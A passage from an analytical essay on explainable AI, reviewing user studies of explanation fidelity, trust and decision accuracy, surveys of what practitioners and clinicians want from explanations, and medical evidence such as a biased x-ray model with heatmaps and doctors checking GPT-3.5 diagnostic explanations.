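Unlike the digit study, Wang, Zhou and colleagues' *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust* varied fidelity. The researchers recruited 30 people through their social networks, and the participants predicted students' grades using LIME or SHAP charts. The researchers edited the high-fidelity charts by hand to match the features that mattered most to the model, and edited the low-fidelity charts to deviate from the model. A third condition had no chart.

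Stated trust did not differ significantly among the three conditions. The study's "behaviour-based trust" score is the share of appropriate decisions people made, so it measures performance rather than trust. People made appropriate decisions more often with either kind of chart than with none, and the study found no significant difference between faithful and unfaithful charts.

The experiment does not show that a false explanation is as good as a true one. Participants were instructed to use the true feature importances as well as the charts, so they had a way to correct a misleading chart. Thirty people are also too few to establish that two conditions are equal. The reported tests also appear to treat each person's three results as coming from three different people, which usually makes real differences harder to detect.

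In another task, Wang and colleagues made two small changes to a student's data and showed an updated chart after each. Some charts stayed stable and others changed a lot. People again reported equal trust, but they made more appropriate decisions with the stable charts. If the model's reasoning had hardly changed, the charts that changed a lot must sometimes have been wrong, so low fidelity may have contributed to the difference.

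Two experiments found clearer harm. *Don't Be Fooled* (2025) paired correct AI advice with incorrect explanations in a study of 160 people. The explanations hurt the joint performance of people and AI, and led people to infer flawed strategies that left them worse at the task afterwards. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), with 136 participants, also found that incorrect explanations affected reliance on the AI and joint performance.

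The lasting effect on skill can increase the harm from a wrong explanation. In the break-even rule for showing an explanation, $c$ is the harm from a wrong one that the user believes. If a loan officer learns a false rule from one explanation and applies it to the next fifty applications, $c$ has to include the harm from all fifty decisions. An experiment that ends when the AI's help ends would miss most of that harm.

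### Persuasion and discrimination

An explanation can improve decisions in two ways. It can help people to tell right outputs from wrong ones, or it can persuade them to accept more of everything, which pays off if the model is usually right. Elementary arithmetic separates the two. Let $m$ be the model error rate, $a$ the share of right outputs that people accept and $w$ the share of wrong outputs that they accept. The share of correct judgements is

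$$(1-m)a + m(1-w)$$

If an explanation raises both $a$ and $w$ by $\delta$, this share rises by $(1-2m)\delta$. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and an explanation makes people accept both its correct and incorrect outputs 10 percentage points more often, their share of correct judgements rises by 8 points, even though they are no better at spotting mistakes. If the model is wrong half the time, the same increase in acceptance doesn't change the share.

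Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used exactly that error rate. They recruited high school graduates and gave each of them eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. For each problem, participants judged whether a language model's answer was correct. Four of the eight answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned a base fee of $3.00 plus $0.25 for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

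- the answer alone
- the answer with the full reasoning that the model, DeepSeek-R1, had written before giving it
- the answer with another model's summary of that reasoning
- a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was right
- a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
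|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The second and last columns of figures both measure false trust. The second shows how many of the model's mistakes the user accepts. The last, which the paper calls the false trust rate, shows how often the answers the user accepts are wrong.

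The table does not support the claim in the paper's introduction that full reasoning and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust over the answer alone. The last column is highest for people who saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8 points. On these figures, both helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

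The evidence for two-sided explanations is also weaker than the abstract suggests. The researchers compared the other four conditions with the two-sided one on correct judgements and on both kinds of acceptance. Two of these 12 comparisons were statistically significant. People who saw the answer alone made fewer correct judgements, and people who saw one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers. The researchers report no correction for multiple tests, and one significant result in 12 could easily arise by chance. Two-sided explanations and full reasoning led to almost the same share of correct judgements.

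Which of those two is better depends on the model's error rate. Reasons for doubt that help people when a model is wrong half the time may do harm when it is rarely wrong, because they would mostly make people reject right answers. If people kept the same acceptance rates with a model that was right 95% of the time, they would judge about 74% of answers correctly with the full reasoning and 67% with two-sided explanations. These figures are only illustrative, since people would probably accept more answers from a better model.

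Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They called the one-sided explanations helpful in 83.0% of cases and the full reasoning in only 56.5%, although a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted more of the answers than when they found it unhelpful (86.7% against 35.6%) but judged them correctly less often (55.8% against 66.7%). A provider that chose explanations by such ratings would therefore favor persuasive ones.

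People may also be unable to recognize unfaithful explanations without a comparison. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and co-authors in which people, when shown responses in isolation, rated those with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

### Familiarity with the problem

Before seeing the model's answer, participants in the exam study said whether they knew the answer, might solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. Those who said they knew also gave their own answer before seeing the model's. Each cell below gives the share of correct judgements, followed by the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

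| Condition | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Full reasoning | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| One-sided | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
| Two-sided | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

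People who knew the answer did best without an explanation, since they could compare the model's answer with their own. In the other two groups, people did better with any kind of explanation than with the answer alone. The researchers recommend two-sided explanations for people who are unsure. The figures support this for people who might have solved the problem with more time, but among those who could not solve it, the full reasoning did slightly better on both measures.

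Some of these cells are very small. The 61.5% for two-sided explanations, for example, fits 8 correct judgements out of 13. The general pattern is plausible, because an explanation can help more when the user can't check the answer in another way. But the ranking of the explanations within each column could easily change in a larger study.

This pattern is awkward for a lender because its experienced staff may get little from explanations, while its newer staff have more to gain but are less able to notice when an explanation is wrong.

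### Where the decision experiments disagree

According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal and co-authors found in 2021 that explanations made people agree more with an AI whether or not it was right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar trade-off with a language model. Explanations raised people's accuracy to 78.2% when the model's answer was right and lowered it to 17.2% when the answer was wrong. Whether such explanations help users overall would depend on how often the model is wrong, so studies with different model error rates could reach opposite conclusions about them.

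In other experiments, explanations changed people's reliance or confidence without improving their accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. Their accuracy did not change significantly, and more persuasive explanations did not lead them to follow the AI more often than neutral ones did.

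Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction and finally saw an explanation. The prediction raised their accuracy to 49.8%. The explanation did not raise it further, although confidence rose over the stages. The test statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so anyone who accepted every prediction could have expected to do much better than the average participant. On this task, participants rejected correct predictions more often than they accepted wrong ones, and a study that counted only trust in wrong predictions would have missed this.

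*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, or 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The confidence interval runs from no effect to a 33% increase in the odds, so the result is only just significant. The effect of explanations on whether people followed the AI's advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The gain could come from people accepting more advice from an AI that was mostly right, or from slightly better judgement. The estimates are too imprecise to tell which.

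Some of the apparent conflict comes from what researchers compare explanations with. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined earlier experiments and found that people perform better with AI support that includes explanations, but that the explanations were not the main cause of the improvement. Someone who sees both a prediction and an explanation may do better than someone working alone because the prediction is good. To measure what the explanation adds, the comparison group has to see the prediction too.

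A later version of this meta-analysis, Haag (2026), covers 4,589 participants. It found larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias, and no significant difference between types of explanation. These results are a reason to be cautious about small studies that recommend one format over another, including the exam study that favored two-sided explanations. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI* also describes the evidence on accuracy and overreliance as inconclusive for feature-based explanations.

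There is more consistent evidence that explanations are associated with trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation. Explanations never raised stated trust in the tweet and digit studies, but the two findings are compatible because an average over 90 studies can include many with no effect or a negative one.

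Higher trust can still make decisions worse. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people with more trust in the AI were more likely to switch to its advice when it was right and they were wrong, but less likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. A moderate rise in trust could therefore help or hurt a lender, depending on how often the model is wrong when her staff would have been right.

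Users' satisfaction with an explanation is also an unreliable measure of how well it helps them perform a task. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared three styles of explanation for predictions about business processes. People found if-then rules the most satisfying and the easiest to understand, but counterfactuals improved their task performance.

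### Do standard metrics match users' ratings?

Developers usually can't run an experiment for every new explanation method, so they rely on automatic metrics. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether the metrics for counterfactuals agree with people's judgments. They generated counterfactuals for models that predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was and whether a patient had heart disease. A sample of 167 people rated 85 of the counterfactuals on five questions, including whether the explanation was plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers tended to correlate, so the researchers also averaged them into one score.

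They compared the ratings with seven metrics:

- the number of features the counterfactual changes
- the total size of the changes
- the distance from the altered case to real cases in the training data
- how unrelated the changed features are to each other
- how confidently the model and a second, independently trained one both assign the altered case to the new class
- whether the altered case lies closer to training cases of its new class than to those of any other class
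- how much of the model's reliance on its most important features, according to SHAP, falls on the changed ones

Across all 85 explanations, only closeness to the new class correlated significantly with the combined rating. The correlation was 0.31, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value.

The pattern also varied between datasets. For mushrooms, several metrics correlated negatively with the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, several correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, no metric correlated significantly. A developer who tuned a method on one dataset could therefore make its explanations less popular on another.

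People's preferences on each dataset are less certain. The researchers conclude that people liked fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms. However, answers ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers reversed the scale before calculating correlations. If they didn't, the signs of the correlations mean the opposite. The finding that the metrics match ratings poorly and inconsistently holds either way.

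Combining the metrics didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations in five kinds of predictive model, and on average the predictions were worse than always guessing the mean rating. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the case they describe in detail, the best combination explained 33% of the variation. That combination was the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

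With its sample, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more within each dataset, so it may have missed weaker ones. Raters also agreed little with each other, which limits how well any metric could predict their average rating.

Ratings are a doubtful standard, so I would not take the mismatch as proof that the metrics are bad. Participants in the exam study preferred one-sided explanations, even though these led them to accept the most wrong answers. A metric that predicted such ratings would give high scores to persuasive explanations. It would be more useful to know whether the metrics predict better decisions, but Liedeker and colleagues did not measure decisions.

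Their study also could not show whether people notice low fidelity. The researchers used only counterfactuals that changed the model's output, so all 85 were correct about the model in that respect. Their method found such a counterfactual for fewer than half of the cases in each dataset: 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in the obesity data and 25 of 60 heart patients. The seven metrics and the ratings do not account for the people who would have received no explanation.

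### What the experiments have not tested

The table compares the designs of the main experiments.

| Study | Fidelity of explanations | Model error rate | Could people check the output? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papenmeier and colleagues | high, low or no explanation | 3%, 24% or 97% | yes | trust and changed labels |
| Ford and colleagues | not varied | 3% to 60% | yes | trust and ratings of outputs |
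| Wang and colleagues | high, low or no explanation | not varied | no | trust and decisions |
| Palod and colleagues | not measured | 50% | seldom | decisions |
| Liedeker and colleagues | all correct about the output | not varied | seldom | ratings |

The experiments provide very little evidence about how much explanation error users can tolerate at a given model error rate when the explanation is their only way to check the output. Only the tweet study varied both fidelity and model error, and its participants could see for themselves whether a tweet was offensive, whereas a loan officer can't see whether an applicant will repay. The bail study barely varied fidelity, and the Anchors study didn't measure decisions.

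Nearly all the participants were lay people doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Experts may be better at rejecting an absurd explanation, but they have habits, workloads and liabilities that a 20-minute online study doesn't reproduce. It is hard to predict whether they would rely on explanations more or less than lay people do. An experienced loan officer might ignore explanations because she trusts her own judgement, or rely on them heavily because she has sixty applications to finish that day.

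A more informative experiment would show loan officers the same past applications while varying the model's accuracy and the explanations' fidelity. It would hide the true outcomes and count separately how often the officers accepted right and wrong outputs. It would also have to be large. By the usual formula, a study with 200 judgements per group, like the exam study, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points in correct judgements. For the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference, it would take about 1,500 judgements per group, or nearly 200 people per group judging eight cases each. The experiment would need even more people than this because judgements by the same person tend to resemble each other.

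## What users say they need

An experiment of that size would be expensive and would cover only one task. A survey of what people want from an explanation is cheaper and can cover many tasks. The answers are fairly good evidence of which qualities people value for which purpose, but poor evidence of how much error they would accept in an explanation, because most people can't see the error.

### Which qualities matter for which use

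*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, a 2022 paper from the human computation conference HCOMP, reports two surveys. In the first, 35 specialists in explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers, rated the importance of 12 qualities of an explanation for each of six uses, from 1 ("not important") to 5 ("very important"). Each specialist pictured one of five applications: personal investment, loan decisions, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting the risk that an offender will commit another crime.

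The second survey went to 32 crowd workers with experience of investing. They considered only the investment application, and they skipped model improvement because most crowd workers have never worked on a model. Beforehand they did a short training exercise on each quality. These are the average ratings across all uses:

| Quality | Meaning in the survey | Specialists | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
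| Faithfulness | truthful about how the AI makes recommendations | 4.30 | 4.38 |
| Translucence | open about the explanation's own limits | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Uncertainty | shows how confident the AI is | 4.15 | 4.26 |
| Stability | consistent for similar cases | 4.01 | 4.15 |
| Interactivity | can answer follow-up questions | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| Comprehensibility | easy to understand | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| Completeness | covers everything the AI uses, or helps with many recommendations | 3.70 | 3.86 |
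| Actionability | helps the user decide what to do next | 3.55 | 3.89 |
| Compactness | gives only necessary information | 3.45 | 2.98 |
| Coherence | fits what the user already knows | 3.23 | 3.71 |
| Personalization | suits the user's needs and preferences | 3.14 | 3.88 |
| Novelty | tells the user something new | 2.82 | 3.04 |

Both groups rated faithfulness highest. The survey's wording doesn't separate matching the model's outputs from giving its real reasons, so respondents may have wanted either. Completeness also combines leaving out no factor with applying to many cases, which is close to coverage. Translucence was rated almost as highly as faithfulness, so people want to know when an explanation holds. An if-then rule includes the conditions under which it applies, while a feature attribution does not.

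The next table breaks down six of the qualities by use. Specialists' ratings come first in each cell and investors' second.

| Use | Faithfulness | Completeness | Stability | Comprehensibility | Interactivity | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a model | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Assessing its capability | 4.1 / 4.1 | 3.2 / 3.7 | 4.0 / 4.1 | 4.2 / 4.3 | 3.8 / 3.8 | 3.6 / 4.3 |
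| Supporting decisions | 4.1 / 4.3 | 3.1 / 3.6 | 3.8 / 3.9 | 4.0 / 4.2 | 4.3 / 3.8 | 3.4 / 3.8 |
| Adapting control | 4.3 / 4.4 | 3.8 / 3.7 | 4.0 / 4.2 | 3.6 / 3.8 | 4.3 / 4.0 | 2.9 / 4.1 |
| Learning about a domain | 4.2 / 4.3 | 4.0 / 4.1 | 4.2 / 4.4 | 4.1 / 4.3 | 3.9 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 4.1 |
| Auditing | 4.5 / 4.8 | 4.4 / 4.2 | 3.8 / 4.1 | 3.5 / 3.7 | 3.9 / 4.0 | 2.6 / 3.2 |

Specialists ranked faithfulness near the top for every use. The rank of completeness varied much more, from last of the 12 for supporting decisions to third for auditing. This makes sense, since a loan officer decides on one application, while an auditor has to approve the model for everyone. Comprehensibility ranked lower for auditing and for adapting control. One specialist commented that when adapting control, "the user has time to stop and think".

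The paper reports that the importance of the qualities varied significantly with the use (p = 0.038). The test statistic printed beside it implies a far smaller p-value, so one of the two is presumably a misprint, but the result is significant either way. The application made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the application doesn't matter, because only about seven specialists rated each one and those who rated medical diagnosis were XAI researchers, not doctors.

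Specialists and investors differed most on personalization, which investors rated 0.7 points higher overall. Specialists cared more about compactness, and about interactivity when the explanation supports a decision. The researchers suggest that specialists imagined users asking the system questions, while investors wanted it to give the right level of detail without being asked. They also warn that the two groups may have understood the terms differently.

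### Ratings without trade-offs

Nobody in the surveys had to give up one quality of an explanation to get another, so the lower ratings are not enough to support the researchers' inference that users would compromise on faithfulness when they assess a model's capability. A person who rates both faithfulness and comprehensibility at 4 hasn't said whether she would accept a false reason in one case out of ten to get a shorter explanation. A high rating also doesn't show which test of faithfulness the explanation should pass.

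The paper also proposes using the ratings as weights. A developer would score a method on all 12 qualities, multiply each score by its importance for the intended use and add up the results. Faithfulness would carry about 11% of the total weight under the two groups' combined ratings for auditing, the use where people cared about it most. A completely unfaithful explanation with full marks for everything else would therefore score about 89%. Setting a minimum for faithfulness first would prevent this, but a developer can't determine that minimum from the surveys.

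### What practitioners report

Moshkovitz, Srinivas, Rudin, Lakkaraju and colleagues surveyed people who had worked with explanations on a recent project (*Position*, ICML 2026). Of the 43 respondents, 34 had used post-hoc methods, and the main results cover only them. About 71% of the 34 worked in academia and 18% in industry, so the sample represents researchers better than companies that deploy models.

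The paper's thesis, stated in its abstract, is that explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows". This rests mostly on earlier work, and the survey results are more favourable. Of the 34 respondents, 44% said the methods had helped significantly with their goals and 32% said moderately. However, 38% reported challenges in fitting explanations into an existing workflow, a result later described in the paper as 38% who "could not" do so. None of the published questions were about whether an explanation had changed a decision or a model.

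The respondents may also be too positive. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part, and that earlier research found that practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

The answers about checking explanations are more worrying. Respondents could pick several:

| How respondents checked that explanations were correct | Share of the 34 |
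|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Didn't check, but expected them to be right because they matched expectations | 14.7% |
| Didn't check, and weren't sure | 8.8% |

More respondents compared explanations with expert knowledge than used any measurement. This comparison tests whether an explanation is plausible, so it can lead people to reject a correct explanation of a faulty model. In a separate question, 44% said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore the existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for real work. But respondents weren't asked for their reasons, and some may not have known how to use the metrics.

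Published research has a different emphasis. The same paper used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences, and found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to include a user study. A manual check of 25 of the model's answers agreed with 22, so the percentages are rough, especially the smaller one.

### How much explanation error clinicians accept

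Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, came close to asking directly about tolerance for error. In 2024 they interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that predicts a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each of two patients, participants saw two explanations from different methods, each listing three factors. For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that had set off the hospital's alarm first, and the other left it out. For the second, both methods listed the right sign but ranked it differently.

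The disagreements didn't worry the clinicians much, as long as the prediction was accurate. Six of the 14 said in some form that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Twelve treated an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. This is sensible for clinicians, who will examine the patient anyway and lose only a few minutes to a wrong factor, but a rejected loan applicant has no similar way to check an explanation.

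Every prediction in the scenarios was right, so the interviews don't show how clinicians would treat a doubtful explanation of a false alarm. They also didn't test tolerance for low fidelity, because the researchers judged the explanations against the sign that triggered the alarm, which is a fact about the patient. The model could have picked up a different sign hours earlier, and then the explanation that looked wrong would have been the faithful one. Rahman and colleagues report no figure for how often an explanation could be wrong before clinicians stopped using it.

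Individual users sometimes had mixed views too. One senior doctor said he could think of many cases where different evidence led to the same conclusion, but he also said that information out of context could make him less certain.

*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* reports a similar view among clinicians who interpret heart traces. Most had no particular wish to know how an algorithm reached its decision as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. But nobody can guarantee accuracy on future patients. A few interviewees wanted explanations partly to learn an algorithm's weaknesses, which might help them notice when it was less accurate than promised.

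Regulators in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) mainly wanted to know that clinicians could use the explanations safely and effectively, and weren't much interested in how a model had decided a particular case.

### Needs that people can't put into words

Some users can't say what they need until they have a system in front of them. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-month study of a Norwegian team building a tool that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would need, but got no useful answers. Then, after three clinicians had made their own decisions, the developers showed them the tool's predictions without explanations and noted what they asked.

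The clinicians were slightly worried about the second infant, but the model gave a risk of 1%. One of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video. In response, the developers provided a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the high-risk stretches and judge for themselves. For the eighth infant, the model gave a risk of 76%, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. They rewatched the video, did a further assessment and kept their conclusion, but decided to follow the child more closely.

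The graph plots the model's own outputs rather than a surrogate's, so it avoids one source of explanation error. It shows when the predicted risk rises but not why. In one flagged stretch the clinicians noticed a clenched fist, and one said she could now compare what she saw with "what the model sees". But the model might have reacted to something else, such as the camera angle. The study covered nine infants and had no later diagnoses to compare against, so it shows that the clinicians found the graph useful but not that it improved their decisions.

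### When "accurate" means "as expected"

When people are asked whether an explanation is accurate, they often judge whether it is plausible. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) sorted clinicians' comments into themes. "Explanation is accurate" covered highlighted words and written reasons that matched the clinicians' expectations, and "explanation is inaccurate" covered those that didn't. A survey of how many clinicians found the explanations accurate would therefore not measure how well the explanations described the model.

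Twelve of the 14 people in the intensive care interviews applied the same standard, saying that agreement with their own thinking fostered trust. Yet coherence, which is almost the same quality, ranked tenth of 12 in both groups in the HCOMP surveys. People apparently rate it as unimportant in the abstract but rely on it when they judge an actual explanation. This is only a plausible reading, because the two samples were very different, but it fits the experiments in which people found one-sided arguments the most helpful. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that persuasive explanations can create.

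Users' satisfaction also depends on things unrelated to fidelity. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that it depended mainly on whether the suggested change seemed feasible and whether people trusted the explanation, and less on completeness. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three explanations of one prediction. Most preferred SHAP because of its graphics, and they found Anchors too superficial. In contrast, most of the students who tested Anchors against LIME had preferred Anchors. The clinicians may have good reasons for wanting more detail, but their preference doesn't indicate which explanation described the model best.

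A survey could measure tolerance for error better by stating error rates and making people choose, for example between a two-line reason that is wrong for one applicant in ten and a full page that is wrong for one in fifty. It could also ask about consequences, which people know far more about than fidelity. Suppose an applicant says that a true reason would save her two months, and that a false one would make her lose six months paying off the wrong debt. By the break-even rule, the explanation is worth showing if it is right more than 75% of the time. She can supply both numbers, but only the lender can measure whether its explanations of refusals reach 75%.

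## Tolerance for error in medicine, credit, criminal justice and recommendation

The loan applicant's 75% depends on how much a true reason would help her and how much a false one would harm her. Both vary between domains, as does the chance that someone catches a false reason before anyone acts on it.

### Medicine: the case for validation

The usual reader of a medical explanation is a clinician deciding about one patient. A wrong explanation wastes a few minutes if she ignores it, but if it persuades her to accept a wrong diagnosis, the patient may get the wrong treatment. She can judge whether the stated reason makes medical sense, but not whether the model used it.

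Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation, which means testing the model's accuracy on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its data and on patients from elsewhere. They also caution against requiring explanations for clinical use.

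Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the reasoning in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*: clinicians often can't tell whether an explanation is sensible for the patient in front of them, so they rely on unsupported intuition. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour.

Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mainly affects images. A highlighted region of a scan doesn't show whether the model recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. In a patient's records, each feature has a clear meaning, so a clinician can consider whether it is reasonable for a prediction to rest on glucose and body mass index. This is only partly convincing, because an attribution can name a clear feature and still be unfaithful to the model. If the model didn't use glucose, its familiar name would make the false explanation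 more believable.

They also argue that a hospital can have both validation and explanation. Clinical trials often have unrepresentative patients and go out of date, and explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before paying for a trial. They respond to the argument that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands by saying that only trained specialists may operate a radiography machine, because its users have to control its failures.

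The best argument for showing clinicians a model's reasons is that this could help them catch failures that appear after validation. A new scanner may change the model's inputs in a way no earlier test covered, and a clinician who sees the model's reasons might notice the problem before it appears in outcome statistics, but only if clinicians do notice bad reasons.

### A biased model with heatmaps that showed the bias

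*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants were given short descriptions, chest x-rays and test results for patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

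Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the x-ray regions behind the predictions. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

| What the clinician saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
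| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore rules out a full recovery, but the heatmaps could still have recovered a substantial part of the loss.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one of the biased models, which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age such as low bone density. This evidence of bias was on the screen, but most of the harm remained. Higher fidelity would not have fixed this, because the clinicians had to recognise what the highlighted area was and conclude that the model was using it wrongly.

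The figures also give a rough idea of how much model error the clinicians could have tolerated. If a share $p$ of patients resembled the biased cases and the rest resembled the standard ones, the AI without heatmaps would improve average accuracy only if $2.9(1-p) > 11.3p$, or $p$ below about 20%. With heatmaps the limit is about 33%, but the difference could be chance, since the study did not establish that the heatmaps helped with the biased model. Both limits allow more error than a hospital would accept in a diagnostic tool, and the harm would fall entirely on the group that the model misjudges.

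### Newer clinical evidence

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the heatmap was added. The increase with the heatmap, about seven of the 875 readings, was not statistically significant, and some of it may be due to practice because the conditions came in a fixed order.

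Another of the eight studies compared three explanation methods with 118 participants. Counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not clinicians. A third study surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heatmaps as understandable and trustworthy, but a survey can't show whether the heatmaps deserved those ratings.

More positive results sometimes come from easier tests. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found the improvement stated in its title, but all the diagnostic advice in the study was correct, so anything that made participants follow it more often would have raised their accuracy.

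There is little evidence that case-by-case explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes, at least with images. Whether they help with patient records is mostly untested, because Rahman and colleagues' interviews about record data included only correct predictions.

### Doctors check a language model's explanations

Clinicians are better placed to catch medical errors in an explanation than errors about the model, but even medical errors proved difficult to catch in one study. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a patient's complaints and a diagnosis and asked it why the complaints fitted the diagnosis. Three experienced doctors then checked the explanations for errors. In the 388 cases where all three accepted the diagnosis, at least two doctors objected to 5% of the explanations, and at least one objected to 30%.

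The doctors judged medical correctness, so neither number measures fidelity error. GPT-3.5 made none of the diagnoses; doctors made those in the first set, and a separate classification model made those in a second set. Results for the second set were similar, with at least two doctors objecting to 20 explanations and at least one objecting to 122. The paper gives the size of this set as both 425 and 445. Its table fits 425, which would make the two rates 5% and 29%.

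Umerenkov and colleagues suggest that the true error rate lies between 5% and 30%. The low figure counts only the 20 of 388 explanations that at least two of the three doctors objected to, and much of that agreement could be coincidence. The doctors objected to 77, 26 and 35 explanations, and if each had picked that many at random, at least two would have objected to the same explanation in about 13 or 14 cases. Requiring a majority may also have discarded many real errors, since the researchers found that objections by a single doctor often raised valid concerns.

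The doctors were also inconsistent over time. More than a month later, they reviewed 131 of the same diagnoses with newly generated explanations, and each doctor gave the same verdict on correctness in 72% to 92% of cases. Some of the changes were legitimate because the explanations were different. A team member with medical training also analysed 40 explanations that at least two doctors had rejected, and found invented symptoms in 24 of them, while the doctors had reported them in 12. Symptoms the patient never mentioned should be among the easiest errors to catch, since the patient's complaints were on the same page.

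The explanations led each doctor to accept between 19 and 41 more of the roughly 475 diagnoses. GPT-3.5 was asked only for supporting reasons, so the explanations were one-sided, like those in the exam study by Palod and colleagues. The doctors also saw the explained version first, which could also have contributed. Current language models are far more capable than GPT-3.5 and probably invent fewer symptoms, but getting three reviewers to agree on what counts as an error is equally hard with any model.

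### What medical regulators ask for

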